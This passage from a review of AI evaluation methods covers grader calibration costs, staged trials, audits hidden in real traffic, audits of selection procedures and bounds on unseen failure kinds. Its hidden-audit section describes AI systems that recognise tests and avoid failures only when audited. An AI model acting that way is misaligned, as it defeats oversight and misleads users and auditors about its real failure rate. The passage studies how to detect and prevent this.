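Planted failures show whether a grader can catch a failure, but to learn how often it errs on real responses, the evaluator needs people to label a random sample from each stratum. Yang and colleagues had two experts independently label a stratified sample of 800 records, then weighted the results back to the full set. The automated grader ranked the five systems in the same order as the experts. It matched the experts' failure rate exactly for one system but understated the rates for two others by 2.0 and 3.7 points, so a single correction for all five would have been wrong for some of them.

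Once people are labelling every stratum, the grader may save little. Choi and colleagues compare the human labels needed to calibrate a grader with the labels needed to estimate the failure rate directly, at equal precision. For a failure rate θ, the direct method needs

θ(1 − θ)(Se + Sp − 1)² ÷ [θ√(Se(1 − Se)) + (1 − θ)√(Sp(1 − Sp))]²

times as many labels as calibration does. In the example with two contexts, the ratio is 1.0 in A, so the grader saves nothing there. In B it is 0.37, so using the grader takes 2.7 times as many human labels as ignoring it. Both figures flatter the grader. They leave out the work of finding enough real failures to calibrate it, and they assume that it grades an unlimited number of responses for free.

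Choi and colleagues studied 56 pairings of a model with another model as its grader. Calibration needed fewer labels than direct checking in six pairings on a text benchmark and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet using it as the grader took four times as many labels as direct checking.

### From benchmark to randomized trial

None of these designs tests what people do with the system's answers. Raman and colleagues propose addressing that question in stages. A health service would start from the benchmark whose documented conditions are closest to its own, then collect a small sample of real conversations and measure how much performance drops on them. After fixing the large drops, it would list the assumptions that conversations can't test, such as whether patients follow the advice. It would rank these by expert judgement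 and look for published evidence on each. If an important assumption has no published evidence, it would run a behavioural study or a randomized trial.

Raman and colleagues answer the objection that this costs too much by saying that the early stages need only a few real conversations. That is a reasonable answer for those stages, but not for the trial. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Bean and colleagues found, 34% against 47%, needs about 220 people per group. Detecting a rise in a failure rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 per group, which is one reason to save trials for common and important outcomes.

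An organisation can sometimes make an assumption true instead of testing it. For example, Raman and colleagues suggest using reminders to bring patients' decisions closer to the model's advice.

### Audits hidden in real traffic

A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in use. deVadoss proposes an audit that the system can't recognise, because the audited cases are real requests. Before the requests arrive, the auditor secretly picks a random subset of them and publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the choice but prevents the auditor from changing it later. The system handles every request as usual. Independent graders then judge the chosen ones, and the auditor reveals the choice.

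deVadoss computes what this prevents. The audit covers 400 cases and the limit on the failure rate is 5%. When the system recognises an audit case, it avoids 60% of the failures it would otherwise commit. The table gives the probability that a system above the limit passes.

| True failure rate | Recognises half of the audit cases | Recognises all of them | Hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.087 | 0.743 | 0.002 |
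| 8% | 0.005 | 0.371 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.000 |

A system that fails 6% of the time and always recognises the audit shows a failure rate of 2.4% in the audit. It would pass a larger audit even more reliably, because 2.4% is below the limit. These calculations use invented rates. To measure the gap on a real software agent, deVadoss proposes running a hidden audit alongside an ordinary one.

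The method works only if graders can recognise failures afterwards, the company doesn't control the graders, and the grading leaves no trace the system could notice. deVadoss also leaves open the problem that a system may change what people ask of it, so that the traffic shifts after the audit. Small subgroups are hard to see, as in any proportional sample, unless the auditor draws extra cases from them.

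A hidden audit also carries the risk that the system must already be in use. The company could limit that risk by capping C at 1% of use, which the worst-case bounds allow if A and B fail 1% of the time. About 50 of every 5,000 requests would then come from C, enough for the planned test of C, which allows up to five failures.

### Auditing the way people use the system

Even a random sample of correctly graded cases can mislead if people use the system differently in deployment. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) studied models that predict how good a design will be, so that researchers don't have to build and measure every candidate. In deployment, the model scores a large pool of candidates and researchers take the one with the highest score. A prediction counts as a failure if it overestimates the design's quality by more than a set margin.

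An ordinary audit checks the predictions for randomly chosen candidates. Ma and Zhao trained two surrogates with the same method and the same kind of data, and the two overestimated similar shares of random candidates (24.7% and 25.2%). When each surrogate was used to select the best of 1,000 candidates, one overestimated its selected candidate 0% of the time and the other 100% of the time. The first surrogate's errors were on candidates it would never select, while the second's were on the candidates it ranked highest.

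Under the homogeneity assumption, the error rate among selected candidates equals the rate among all candidates. Selection can make this assumption fail badly. If a fraction p of candidates is overrated, the chance that the winner of a pool of N is overrated can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)^N. To keep that chance below 1% for pools of 100, a random audit would have to show that p is below about 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 checks with no errors. Ma and Zhao instead audit the whole procedure by drawing a pool, letting the surrogate choose, and measuring only its choice. About 300 rounds without a failure then establish a failure rate below 1%.

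Many AI products select in a similar way, for example by generating several drafts and showing the one that a scoring model rates highest. An evaluation of random drafts could miss failures that the scoring model rates highly. The study covers searches over machine-learning settings and network designs with known answers, so it shows how far the rates can diverge but not how often they diverge in products.

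### Out of reach

Each design measures the system and its users as they are during the test. Ma and Zhao treat an audit result as expired when the model or the candidates change. Their renewed audits took 120 measurements each, the same as the originals. All 24 renewals held after the search goal changed, and all 48 held after the candidate pool changed. A company can likewise renew its audit after changes it notices, but no audit can sample a use that doesn't exist yet.

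Most designs cannot test for rare catastrophes because they would need too many cases. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million independent prompts with no failures. For harms too rare for a feasible benchmark to detect, Kaur recommends another kind of evidence, and shows that a more sensitive grader or a procedure that better separates dangerous models from safe ones helps more than extra prompts. Stratifying can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed if someone knows which requests carry the risk. If a harm occurs once in a million requests, but only in a group that makes up 0.01% of them, the rate inside the group is 1%, and 299 prompts from that group with no failures would rule it out.

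That leaves the strata and failures that nobody thought to define. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) bounds the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testing hasn't yet revealed. The idea goes back to a 1953 estimate that the chance of the next animal belonging to an unseen species is roughly the share of the sample made up of species seen exactly once. If 40 of 1,000 test sessions each showed a kind of failure seen in no other session, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 4%. The paper's upper bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so they can stop testing as soon as it is low enough.

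The failures in about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents fell into 538 kinds. In repeated draws from these sessions, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. A version that relied mostly on automated labels cut the human labels to 896 but needed 8,943 sessions. The bound depends on how finely the developer divides failures into kinds, because new kinds stop appearing sooner when the categories are broad. It also does not measure how harmful a new kind would be.

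The sessions must come from the deployment mixture, or from another mixture that differs from it in known and limited ways. A developer could meet that condition for A and B, but without sessions from C, the bound would not cover C.
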